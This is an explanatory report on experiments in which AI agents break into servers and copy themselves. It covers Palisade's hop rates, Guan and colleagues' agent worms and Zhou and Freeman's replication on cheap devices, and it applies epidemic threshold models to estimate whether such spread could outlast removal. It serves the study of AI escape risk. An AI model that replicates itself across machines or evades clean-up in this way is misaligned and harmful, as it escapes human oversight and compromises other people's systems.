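Qwen3.5-122B had more trouble copying itself than breaking in. It took full control of the first target in 30 of 47 runs but produced a working copy in only 9 of those 30. Air and colleagues then saved successful copies, restarted them and aimed them at other targets. At the second hop, the agents took control in 107 of 114 runs and produced 10 working copies. At the third, they took control in 90 of 94 runs and produced 6. The share of runs that produced a working copy therefore fell from 19% to 9% to 6%, even though the agents took control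 more often.

The targets differed from hop to hop, so the copies were not necessarily worse than the original. Air and colleagues think the copies mostly kept their abilities. They attribute typical failures at the installation stage to transfers that timed out and to agents that filled their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Applying the first hop's 19% success rate to every generation would still have overestimated the number of copies at the third hop six- to sevenfold, because the errors at the second and third hops multiply.

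In those runs, the experimenters started each new attack. When the agent had to launch the next attack itself, 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B produced a working copy. Air and colleagues call this close to the ordinary rates, but three successes are too few to confirm this.

Qwen3.6-27B also completed one chain with no human help after the start. It made three hops across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India before the researchers ended the experiment. If each hop had a one-in-three chance of success, only about one launch in 27 would get that far. The chain shows that a copy can continue the process, but it adds little to the estimate of p.

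Outside experts have questioned the choice of targets more than how the results were counted. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that the systems were intentionally vulnerable, and the experts it interviewed worried more about criminals automating known techniques than about AI getting out of control. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes a critic, O'Reilly, who also pointed out that the weaknesses were put there deliberately. He added that malware has copied itself for decades and that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with a local language model.

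Air and colleagues concede most of this. Each server had one easy weakness, had no defensive software, and exposed login details in a way real servers rarely do. The agent also knew the target's name in advance. They expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. The critics are right that 33% is a rate for easy targets, and real targets would lower v as well as p. Palisade's public simulator, which The Decoder describes, extrapolates what would happen if agents spread as well in the real world as in the tests, so its results depend on that assumption.

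### From stage rates to a hop rate

The most detailed data come from Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices, and let it spread for seven days. The agents used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). The researchers confirmed each infection by checking the machines from outside, because the agents could alter their own logs.

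By the end of a run, the agents had gained administrator access to an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and had copied themselves to 20.4 of those, or 62% of the network. The paper describes the 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but they are 70% of it. The higher figure seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines on which the agents had correctly identified a weakness.

Guan and colleagues also report how often attempts got through each stage. These rates have different denominators, so they are easy to combine wrongly.

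| Stage | Success rate | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identifies the weakness | 82% | all attempts |
| Agent gains administrator access | 52–55% | attempts that identified the weakness |
| Agent gains administrator access | 44% | all attempts |
| A new copy runs | 88% | machines with administrator access |

The chance of a hop is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the agent has passed the one before:

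0.82 × 0.54 × 0.88 ≈ 0.39

The 44% already includes the attempts that failed to identify the weakness, so 0.44 × 0.88 gives the same answer. Multiplying 82%, 44% and 88% would count those failures twice and give 32%.

The 39% is an average over machines, with each machine weighted equally. Pooling the attempts gives a lower rate because the agents kept returning to the hardest machines. They gained administrator access to one machine in all 15 attempts, but to another in only 1 of 54. The paper's results for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. Multiplying that by 88% gives a hop rate of 30%. The 39% suits an agent that tries each machine once, while the 30% suits one that keeps retrying the machines it has not yet compromised.

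This spread between machines also means that attempts on the same machine aren't independent. If they were, and each had a 39% chance, at least one of five attempts would succeed 92% of the time. But if several attempts on a machine have failed, it is probably one of the hard ones, and another attempt on it is less likely to succeed than an attempt on a fresh machine.

The 88% may be somewhat high. It equals 20.4 divided by 23.1, so it looks like a rate per machine. If so, a machine on which the agent needed several tries to start a copy would still count as a success.

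As in the Palisade experiments, every machine had at least one weakness and ran no defensive software. Each machine could also reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. They expect that even basic segmentation, which divides a network into parts and limits traffic between them, would substantially limit the spread. However, the agent was also limited. They deliberately gave it no means of concealment, and they attribute most of the failures to the limits of a small model. They have withheld the model's name and much of the design to prevent misuse, so the rates are hard for others to check.

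The agents gained administrator access in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines whose weaknesses became public only after the model was trained. In the epidemic models, a conventional worm's v can only shrink as owners patch their machines, but an agent's v can also grow whenever somebody publishes a new weakness.

The other result comes from a run that Guan and colleagues excluded from their averages. They had accidentally left a file with the network's management passwords where the agents could find it, and the infection spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours they stopped all the agents except one they had overlooked, and the infection grew back from it. The success rate can evidently jump in the middle of an outbreak, for all the copies at once.

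### Which machines can host a model?

In the 15 main runs by Guan and colleagues, infected machines sent their requests to a shared set of 30 GPUs outside the network instead of running the language model themselves. The researchers separately tested whether the agent could also get a model running, using the five machines in the network that represented computers with a GPU. Starting with administrator access, the agent got both a model and a new copy of itself running in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). It got a copy running without its own model in 30 of 32 (94%).

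In the main runs, the agents had gained administrator access to those same five machines in 56 of 108 attempts. Combining the two results gives a rate for a hop that leaves a self-sufficient copy:

0.52 × 0.69 ≈ 0.36

This is the study's closest equivalent to the 33% that Air and colleagues measured for Qwen3.6-27B, and the two figures are similar, although the targets and software differed.

An infected machine without its own model can still help an infection spread, but it depends on a model running elsewhere. Guan and colleagues designed the agents to switch to another model host if one failed, so defenders would have to remove every host to disable all the copies that rely on them. Closing an account would similarly disable the agents that use it to call a hosted model.

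The hardware requirement also limits v. The model that Guan and colleagues used needs a GPU with 80 GB of memory. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one GPU of that size and Qwen3.5-122B on two. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue and reported prices that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them with enough memory. This is a generous upper bound on the number of possible hosts because Nvidia's data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment, one server often holds eight GPUs, and an outside attacker cannot reach many of the servers. Air and colleagues consider the share of internet-facing servers with suitable GPUs still small.

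Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, argue in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap connected devices. To test whether such hardware could run a useful model, they spread a model with 26 billion parameters over 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory apiece. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a short paragraph would take several minutes.

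The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so this test measured hosting rather than spread. Each working copy occupied 15 devices, so counting infected devices would overstate the number of working copies fifteenfold. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports the researchers' estimate that a network of two million such devices, the peak size of the real botnet Kimwolf, could run about 133,000 copies with the combined output of roughly 40 high-end GPUs.

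Running a smaller model on a single device avoids this problem, but the model is less capable. Saxton ran a model with one billion parameters on a home computer with 4 GB of memory. It wrote about 13 tokens a second and passed six of eight simple checks, but when asked to switch on a light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command anyway. A version with four billion parameters did not fit in the free memory. Saxton tested only one machine for one evening, but the result illustrates how far the smallest models are from being able to plan a hop to another machine.

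*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which Zhou and Freeman tested spread. They set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and placed an agent on one. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to 华尔街见闻. These are counts of devices reached by the end of a trial, so they do not give a success rate per attempt.

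GLM-5.2 also installed a separate model, with eight billion parameters, instead of copying itself. That model probably could not have continued spreading unaided. In the same research, models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. As in Palisade's Claude result, a capable model spread a less capable one, but the limitation is greater here.

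The small models did better at the set-up stage alone. One with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan also reports that success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, when copies could use notes from earlier copies. But Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell over three hops in the Palisade experiments, so a constant p could be too high or too low.

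Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed the study on social media. Nolan quotes three of his objections: the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and the target devices required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and he thought it had still failed to show what the headline claimed. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) takes the milder view that the threat is less novel than it seems.

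The missing login is the most important objection for p, because it removes the stage at which more than half of the attempts in Guan and colleagues' network failed. Zhou and Freeman accept this objection and call their spread results an upper bound. Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

Kurtzer's point about instructions concerns the source of the first infection, not how well it spreads. A person who released such an agent would also instruct it to spread. The objection is stronger against the idea that an AI system might start replicating on its own initiative. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations up to 2025, although scores on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

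### How long does a hop take?

The three-hop chain in the Palisade experiments took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop. Air and colleagues give a general range of 30 to 60 minutes per replication. Both figures are for successful replications, but the attempt time T must also include failures, so it could be much longer or shorter than 54 minutes depending on how soon an agent gives up. The agents also knew where their target was, so the time excludes any search.

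Each hop includes the time needed to transfer the model's weights, which are about 119 GB for Qwen3.5-122B. The transfer takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, a good connection for a rented server, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. Air and colleagues list large file transfers among the signs that could reveal a copying agent, but note that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models.

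Guan and colleagues found that their agents needed about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations in seven days, so even the fastest lines took about 1.4 days per generation.

The number of infected machines grew roughly in a straight line at first and then slowed. The SI model predicts exponential early growth, since every new copy should add more attempts. The 996 attempts work out at about nine a day in each run. If that pace was steady, a lone copy made an attempt every two to three hours, while each of ten copies made about one a day. The shared GPUs may explain why growth wasn't exponential, because each run could have only about ten requests in progress at once, however many copies were waiting. The agents also used up the easy targets first. Whichever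 mattered more, the five days depend on the size of the network and the supply of computing power, and can't simply be converted into a β for a larger population.

Guan and colleagues warn that their times may also be optimistic because the shared GPUs were available from the beginning. A real infection that started from one machine with a model might have been slower. They expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten the times.

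For small models on cheap devices, Zhou and Freeman give a doubling time of days, which Nolan reports as every few days. This must be an extrapolation, since a population can double only three times across eight devices. The TV boxes are slow enough to make it plausible. At 0.39 tokens a second, a model produces about 34,000 tokens a day. If an attempt required 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands, it would take about three days, plus time for transfers and reading the results.

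A doubling time, like the growth curves of past worms, does not determine p, v, T and the removal rate individually, so it can't show whether the outbreak would survive clean-up. Zhou and Freeman base their concern less on speed than on the difficulty of removal. No company controls where an open-weight model runs, so there is no central point at which to shut the copies down.

### How quickly do the rates go out of date?

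Air and colleagues ran the same test on three generations of Claude. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 2 of 36 runs (6%). Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did so in 6 of 37 (16%), and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 29 of 36 (81%). The success rate of OpenAI's models also rose over a similar period, from 0 of 47 runs with GPT-5 to 12 of 36 (33%) with GPT-5.4.

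Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance in the simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. That would close the gap between the model that does the spreading and the model it installs, but the objection about devices without a login would still apply.

The success rate for break-ins may also rise. Guan and colleagues found that most of the failed break-ins they recorded came from faulty code rather than a wrong strategy, and they expect models to get better at writing code. Air and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by the security company AISLE that open-weight models can already match frontier models on some offensive cybersecurity tasks.

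Better break-ins would raise p more in some settings than in others. If every break-in had succeeded in Guan and colleagues' network, the hop rate would have risen from 39% to at most 88%, or to about 69% for copies with their own model. The rate for Qwen3.5-122B's second hop would have stayed at about 9%, because the agents already took control of the target in 94% of runs but then usually failed to get a copy working.

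Claude's results also improved because of the later stages. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in all but one. The newer models were much better at getting the copied model to run.

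## What do slow and unreliable hops do to the threshold and to the speed of spread?

An infected machine lasts for a time L, on average, before somebody removes it, and each attempt on another machine takes an average time T. It therefore makes about L/T attempts. Each attempt reaches a vulnerable machine with probability v and works on that machine with probability p, so the average number of new infections is

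R0 = p·v·L/T.

The ratio pvL/T is the β/γ of the simple models, with β = pv/T and γ = 1/L. Spread can sustain itself if a copy lasts long enough to make more than 1/(pv) attempts. T affects this threshold only through its ratio to L, so spread can sustain itself even with slow hops if removal is slow enough.

*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) derives the same condition for an agent that asks permission to launch other agents. If each agent makes b requests and each request has a chance p of approval, the average number of offspring is bp, and the population is certain to die out if bp is 1 or less. In simulations with an average of three offspring, populations that did not die out reached 100,000 agents in a median of 11 generations. That would take 11 hours if each generation took one hour, or about four months if each took ten days.

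A version by Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, counts gains and losses over one attempt. Each agent succeeds with probability q, each success adds κ (kappa) agents, and a fraction μ of the population is lost during the attempt. The population grows if q exceeds μ/κ. If κ = 1, q = pv and μ = T/L, this condition is again R0 > 1. Attempt time affects the threshold as well as the speed, because μ is the loss per attempt. If defenders remove a fixed share of copies per day, slower attempts raise μ, and with it the success rate needed for growth.

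### A worked illustration

The numbers below are an illustration, not a forecast. They are based on p = 0.33, from laboratory tests of Qwen3.6-27B on easy targets, and T = 50 minutes, from the same model's three-hop chain.

| Vulnerable share v | Attempts per new infection | Lifetime at which R0 = 1 | Doubling time without removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (every target) | 3 | 2.5 hours | 105 minutes |
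| 1 in 10 | 30 | 25 hours | 17.5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 303 | 10.5 days | 7.3 days |

The doubling times in the table are the shortest the agent could achieve. If copies lasted twice as long as the threshold lifetime, R0 would be 2 and the population's doubling time would be twice what the table shows.

The Decoder gives the 50 minutes as an average per successful hop, so using it for failed attempts too is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. If every target is vulnerable, a copy fails about twice for each success. The threshold lifetime would then be 1.2 hours if failures took 10 minutes each and 4.2 hours if they took 100. If 1 target in 100 is vulnerable, a copy fails about 300 times for each success, so the threshold lifetime depends almost entirely on how long failures take. Failures of 10 minutes would reduce it from 10.5 days to about 2 days. Nobody has published how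 long the failed attempts took.

The formula also counts fractions of attempts. If a copy can be removed at any moment, removal usually interrupts an attempt, so each copy loses about half an attempt on average. Accounting for this loss raises the threshold lifetime in the top row from 2.5 to 2.9 hours and makes almost no difference in the bottom row.

### From R0 to a growth rate

Predicting speed from R0 also requires the generation time, and the mean alone isn't enough. The link, as Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006) showed in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, depends on the whole distribution of generation times:

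1/R0 = average of e^(−ra),

where r is the growth rate and a is the time from one infection to an infection it causes. In an outbreak growing at rate r, there were fewer infections a days ago than today, by a factor of e^(−ra). Today's new infections come from those smaller, earlier groups, and R0 has to be just large enough to make up the difference.

If infections spread at a constant rate and end at a constant rate, as in the simple SIR model, generation times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common. The equation then becomes R0 = 1 + rG, where G is the mean generation time. If every generation takes exactly G, it becomes R0 = e^(rG). For distributions in between, *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a formula based on the gamma distribution, which ranges from the exponential case to the fixed one. The table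 applies these formulas to a mean generation time of ten days.

| Generation times, mean 10 days | Doubling time, R0 = 3 | Doubling time, R0 = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 3.5 days | 35 days |
| Gamma, standard deviation 5 days | 5.5 days | 37 days |
| All exactly 10 days | 6.3 days | 38 days |

Variation in delay speeds up growth because early infections have time to cause others, which more than offsets the late ones. The effect is large well above the threshold and small close to it.

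Over many generations, the timing of successes can greatly change the projected number of copies. According to The Decoder, Palisade's public simulator projected 13,000 copies within twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with unlimited targets. Sixteen rounds of 45 minutes, in which every copy makes one attempt with an 81% chance of success, would give about the same total. If successes instead came at random moments at the same average rate, as in the SI model, twelve hours would produce about 425,000 copies. The SI total is higher because the model assumes that a copy can succeed a minute after it starts running, which is impossible if an attempt takes 45 minutes. The assumption hardly matters when success is rare. In the illustration above, attempts of exactly 50 minutes raise the doubling time from 105 to 122 minutes if every target is vulnerable, but leave it at 7.3 days if 1 in 100 is.

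Researchers can also use the same equation to estimate R0 from an observed growth rate. Wallinga and Lipsitch did this for the 1918 influenza pandemic, using a growth rate of 0.20 per day and a mean generation time of 2.85 days. The SIR formula gives an R0 of 1.57 and the fixed-interval formula gives 1.77, while generation times observed in Japanese households give 1.73. Wallinga and Lipsitch also proved that the fixed-interval value is an upper bound for a growing epidemic. An agent population that doubled once per mean generation time would therefore have an R0 of at most 2, or 1.69 if the SIR formula applied.

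The estimates can differ by much more. Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005), in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, fitted two models to an influenza outbreak at an English boarding school. The fitted curves looked similar, but the model without a delay between infection and infectiousness gave an R0 of 3.74, while the model with a delay gave 35.9. They attribute part of this gap to the small population of 763. A laboratory network of a few dozen machines is even smaller, so its growth curve is a poor basis for estimating R0.

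### Set-up time

A new copy may need time before its first attempt, for example to load the model, which slows growth. In the illustration, with every target vulnerable and no removal, the population doubles every 105 minutes if copies need no set-up. If each copy needs exactly one day of set-up, it doubles every 9.7 hours. If set-up times instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one day, it doubles every 6.3 hours, because about 4% of copies are ready within the first hour. A simple model with exponential waiting times would therefore overestimate how fast agents spread when they all need the same long set-up.

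If copies are removed at a constant rate and last L days on average, a copy survives a set-up period of S days with probability e^(−S/L), and R0 is multiplied by that probability. One day of set-up reduces R0 by about 10% if copies last ten days on average and by 63% if they last one day.

The shape of the lifetime distribution affects speed in the opposite direction. If every infection lasts exactly ten days and causes new infections at a steady rate, the mean generation time is five days. With exponential lifetimes of the same average length, a few long-lived infections cause many of the later cases, and the mean generation time is ten days. At an R0 of 3, the doubling time is 2.5 days with fixed lifetimes and 3.5 days with exponential ones. Wearing and colleagues found that, at an R0 of 5, the epidemic in the exponential model also grew more slowly, peaked lower and lasted almost twice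 as long.

Published copying experiments measure set-up time only as part of a whole hop. Air and colleagues' 30 to 60 minutes per replication includes transferring the weights and starting the model, so adding a separate set-up time for those steps would count them twice. Their figure is only a range, but the equation requires the full distribution.

### Parallel attempts and shared computing power

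If a copy makes k attempts at once and each runs as fast as it would alone, R0 and the infection rate both rise k-fold. Code Red made several attempts a second this way, although most got no answer. A language model's attempts compete for the same processor, so running k of them may lengthen T. If they slowed one another k-fold, parallel attempts would change neither the average R0 nor the average rate of new infections. None of the copying experiments varied the number of attempts per copy to measure this.

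Copies that share a fixed supply of computing power run into a limit as their number grows. Suppose the hardware can support c attempts at a time. With fewer than c copies, each one works at full speed and the formula for R0 holds, so the threshold doesn't move. With more than c copies, new infections arise at the constant rate c·pv/T, and the population grows in a straight line. If defenders remove each copy after an average time L, growth stops at

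N = c × R0.

With room for ten attempts and an R0 of 3, the population levels off at 30 copies, even if thousands of vulnerable machines remain.

This effect could explain the linear growth in the network that Guan and colleagues built. But they did not vary the size of the shared GPU pool, so their experiment can't separate this effect from the loss of easy targets. They argue that the pool did not inflate overall success, because a copy could always fall back on a model that was already running.

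If infected machines supply the computing power themselves, c grows with the population and the ceiling disappears. Five of the 33 machines in Guan and colleagues' network represented computers with a GPU. If infections reached a representative mix of machines, growth would be slower than the formula predicts unless each GPU machine could serve six or seven copies at full speed.

When hosts are too small to run a model alone, several must be infected to produce one working copy. Each copy in Zhou and Freeman's hosting test occupied 15 TV boxes, so an agent would need 15 successful infections to produce one more copy. This divides R0, counted in working copies, by 15. If losing any one box also stopped the copy, and boxes failed independently, the copy would last only a fifteenth as long as a box, and R0 would fall by another factor of 15. No experiment has measured either effect.

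### Targets used up locally

The formula assumes that a copy never runs out of new machines to try, but a real copy may be able to reach only a few. From inside a closed network of 33 machines, one copy can infect at most 32 others, however long it lasts. A long lifetime can therefore make up for slow hops only until the copy has tried most of the machines it can reach. After that, it can only retry machines that are already infected or hard to get into.

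Growth also slows as local targets run out, because several copies end up working on the same few machines. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a simulation of infections passing between agents, the reproduction number fell below 1 as uninfected agents became scarce, and total infections grew roughly linearly. The median generation time was ten time steps for every model tested, with the middle half of values between 7 and 16. Generation time mainly reflected how often the schedule gave each agent a turn, so replacing the model would probably have changed the number of infections per agent more than the generation time.

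Competition for targets also biases measurements of generation time. *Generation interval contraction and epidemic data analysis* (2007) proves that the mean generation time gets shorter when a susceptible person is at risk from several infected people at once, because only the first transmission to that person enters the data. *Network structure induced bias in estimates of intrinsic generation times* distinguishes these observed times from intrinsic ones, which describe how an infection would spread in a fully susceptible population that mixes at random. Wallinga and Lipsitch's equation requires the intrinsic times, so using times observed where infected people compete for targets would underestimate R0 for a given growth rate.

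The best evidence on local depletion among copying agents comes from Guan and colleagues' network. It had no removal, so it can't show how depletion and removal combine.

### Success that varies between machines and models

Differences between targets affect the early R0 only through the average success rate, provided that copies choose targets at random and all infected machines spread equally well. Suppose copies succeed 60% of the time against half of the machines and 6% against the other half. The outbreak starts just as it would if they succeeded 33% of the time against every machine, but it slows down sooner because the easy machines tend to be infected first. Once copies have infected 80% of the easy machines, they have infected only 15% of the hard ones, and their average chance against a remaining machine has fallen to 16%.

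R0 is higher than the formula gives with average values of p and L if the machines that are easiest to infect also stay infected longest, which seems likely for neglected machines. For example, if infections last an average of 15 days on the easier half of machines and 5 days on the harder half, the overall average is still 10 days, but R0 is 41% higher because most infections are on the machines that stay infected longer. Guan and colleagues measured success rates for each machine but did not simulate clean-up, so the size of this effect is unknown.

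When infections come in different types, a next-generation matrix replaces the single product. Its entries give the number of new infections of each type caused by one infection of each type. R0 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which infections multiply per generation once the mix of types is stable. Wu and colleagues define such a matrix for populations of agents that run on different models, with a separate rate of spread for each pair of models and a separate removal rate for each source.

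In the Palisade results, Claude Opus 4.6 produces Qwen3.5-122B copies but no Claude copies, so the largest eigenvalue depends only on Qwen's 19% success rate. If every target is vulnerable, R0 for sustained spread is 0.19·L/T, and Claude's 81% success rate affects only the initial number of Qwen copies. A single Claude agent and its Qwen descendants would produce about 65 copies in the same 16 rounds that turned one agent into about 13,000 at an 81% success rate.

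The threshold stays at an average of one new infection per infected copy even if a few copies cause most of the infections. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that large outbreaks can occur below the threshold in that case.

### Success that improves with experience or numbers

A copy that learns during its lifetime succeeds more often in later attempts. This raises R0, but by less if defenders remove most copies before those copies have learned much. The extra infections speed up growth less than the same number of early ones would, because they come late in a copy's lifetime.

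What copies learn and pass on can affect the threshold more. If the success rate of whole hops rose from 45% to 84%, as it did for the set-up task in Zhou and Freeman's tests, and each copy made two attempts, R0 would rise from 0.9 to 1.7. An outbreak that began below the threshold could then cross it if it lasted long enough. Air and colleagues found that success rates fell over three hops. At those rates, with ten attempts per copy, the average number of new copies per copy would drop from 1.9 to 0.9 and then to 0.6, though the change of targets may explain that decline.

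*Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) considers inherited changes, some of which can produce a variant with a reproduction number (R0) above 1. With an R0 of 0.9, a seed leads to nine further copies on average before its line dies out. If each copy had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being such a variant, about one seed in 110 would produce one. A safety assessment based only on the original agent's R0 would not account for this risk. No experiment has measured how often such variants arise.

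Success could also rise with the number of copies working together. In the second model by Crawley and Tanaka, the whole population collaborates on each attempt, and every doubling of its size reduces the chance of failure by a fixed percentage. The population then shrinks below a critical size and grows above it, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, and growth requires 20%. If each doubling cuts the chance of failure by 2.4%, the population grows once it exceeds about 463 agents. A test of 16 agents would find a shrinking population and would not reveal that a larger one could grow.

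The critical size is very sensitive to the benefit of collaboration, which nobody has measured for copying. Halving the exponent that sets this benefit raises the critical size from 463 to about 13,400 agents, and doubling the exponent lowers it to 86. The model also assumes that one joint success adds copies in proportion to the whole population. That could be true if the agents found a password that opened thousands of machines. If a joint success opened only one machine, each agent would add fewer copies on average as the population grew, and the threshold effect would disappear.

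Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework rather than a quantitative prediction. They support it by citing Zhan and colleagues, who found that pass rates on software reproduction tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024 agents. Those tasks differ from installing a copy of an agent on another machine. OpenAI has published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks, which are more similar to installing a copy, but only for up to 16 agents. The company has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem.

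## Do highly connected machines or agents remove the threshold?

The formula R0 = pvL/T assumes that every copy makes attempts at the same pace and that every machine is equally likely to be the next target. In real networks, some machines have many more connections than others. Each machine, person or agent in a network is called a node, its number of connections is its degree, and a node with a very high degree is a hub. A hub can catch an infection from many nodes and pass it on to many others. In 2001, two physicists showed that in a standard model, hubs can lower the threshold to zero, so that an infection could persist no matter how rarely its attempts to spread succeeded.

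### Why hubs lower the threshold

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) analysed reports of 814 computer viruses published by the *Virus Bulletin* between February 1996 and March 2000. Many viruses vanished within two months. The rest died out slowly, with a typical lifetime of about 14 months for two of the three types and six to nine months for the third, although anti-virus software was usually available within days or weeks of the first report. The surviving viruses also stayed very rare. In the simple SIS model, a virus that persists on one computer in a thousand must have an R0 of about 1.001. It would be a strange coincidence if every surviving virus were that close to the threshold.

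Their explanation was that viruses spread over scale-free networks. In such a network, the share of nodes with k connections is proportional to k^(−α), where α is called the exponent. With α = 2.5, nodes with 200 connections are 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 100, and nodes with 400 are 5.7 times rarer again. Very large hubs are therefore uncommon but do occur, whereas a purely random network has practically none.

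Let λ be the rate at which an infected node infects any one susceptible neighbour, divided by the removal rate. If ρ_k is the infected fraction of the nodes with degree k, and time is measured in infectious lifetimes, then

dρ_k/dt = −ρ_k + λk(1 − ρ_k)Θ.

The first term is removal. In the second, a node with k connections has k routes by which the infection can arrive, and Θ is the chance that a given connection leads to an infected node. Hubs have more connections, so they count for more in Θ:

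Θ = Σ k·P(k)·ρ_k / ⟨k⟩,

where P(k) is the share of nodes with degree k and ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree. At the start of an outbreak, 1 − ρ_k is close to 1. Multiplying the first equation by k·P(k)/⟨k⟩ and adding up over all degrees then gives

dΘ/dt = (λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1)Θ,

so the infection grows only if λ is above

λ_c = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩,

the mean degree divided by the mean squared degree. Degree enters twice because a hub with k connections is k times as easy to infect as a node with one, and infects others k times as fast.

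If every node has six connections, the mean squared degree is 36 and the threshold is 1/6. Hubs raise the mean squared degree much more than the mean. In an infinite scale-free network with an exponent between 2 and 3, the mean degree is finite but the mean squared degree is infinite, so the threshold is zero.

Simulations supported this. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani measured a threshold of 0.164 on a network with mean degree 6 and no large hubs, close to the predicted 1/6. On a scale-free network with the same mean degree, the infected share shrank as they lowered λ, but they found no threshold.

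Even when the threshold is zero, an infection may persist in very few nodes. For a network with an exponent of 3 and at least m connections per node, the long-run fraction of infected nodes is roughly 2e^(−1/(mλ)). With m = 3, that is about 7% at λ = 0.1, one node in 400 at λ = 0.05 and one in nine million at λ = 0.02. This could explain how viruses with quite different values of λ all persist at low levels.

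The virus data are weak evidence for this explanation, however, because they record how long viruses lasted, not who exchanged files or email with whom. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani inferred the structure of the contact network from that of the internet. They also wrote that real data had never shown a virus growing exponentially. Code Red grew exponentially in July of the same year, although it tried addresses at random and needed no network of contacts.

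### Finite networks and permanent removal

Every real network is finite, so its largest hub has a limited number of connections and its threshold is above zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated this threshold in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002). With 10,000 nodes and a degree exponent of 2.5, it is about a seventh of the value for a uniform network, in which every node has the same degree. With an exponent of 3, it is about 2/(m ln N), where N is the number of nodes and m is the minimum degree. If m = 3, the threshold is 0.072 for 10,000 nodes and 0.048 for a million, compared with 0.167 for a uniform network with six connections per node. The threshold falls very slowly as the network grows, but even a network of modest size has a much lower threshold than a uniform network with the same mean degree.

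Factors other than network size may also limit the largest degree. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives the example that one person can maintain relationships with only 100 to 200 people. It warns that such limits do not justify ignoring the differences between nodes.

The formula ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ also gives the same answer for all networks with the same degrees, however the nodes are connected. In 2003, Wang and colleagues proposed a threshold for any particular network. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, developed it further. Their method starts from the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair. If Λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, then

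λ_c = 1/Λ.

The eigenvalue is the factor by which the number of paths through the network eventually multiplies with each extra step. Multiplying it by λ gives the growth in infections per generation. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) still uses this definition. In simulations by Chakrabarti and colleagues on real and artificial networks, infections died out below the predicted threshold and survived above it. The calculation assumes that the states of neighbouring nodes are independent. But an infected node's neighbours are more likely than average to be infected already, so the true threshold can be somewhat higher.

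A single hub can keep an infection going. Consider a hub with k neighbours that have no other connections. An infected hub infects about λk of them before its removal, and each of those has a chance of about λ of reinfecting it, so the cycle sustains itself once λ²k exceeds 1. At λ = 0.1 the hub needs more than 100 neighbours, and at λ = 0.01 more than 10,000. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, found that the largest hub in a fixed network can act as a permanent source of infection in this way.

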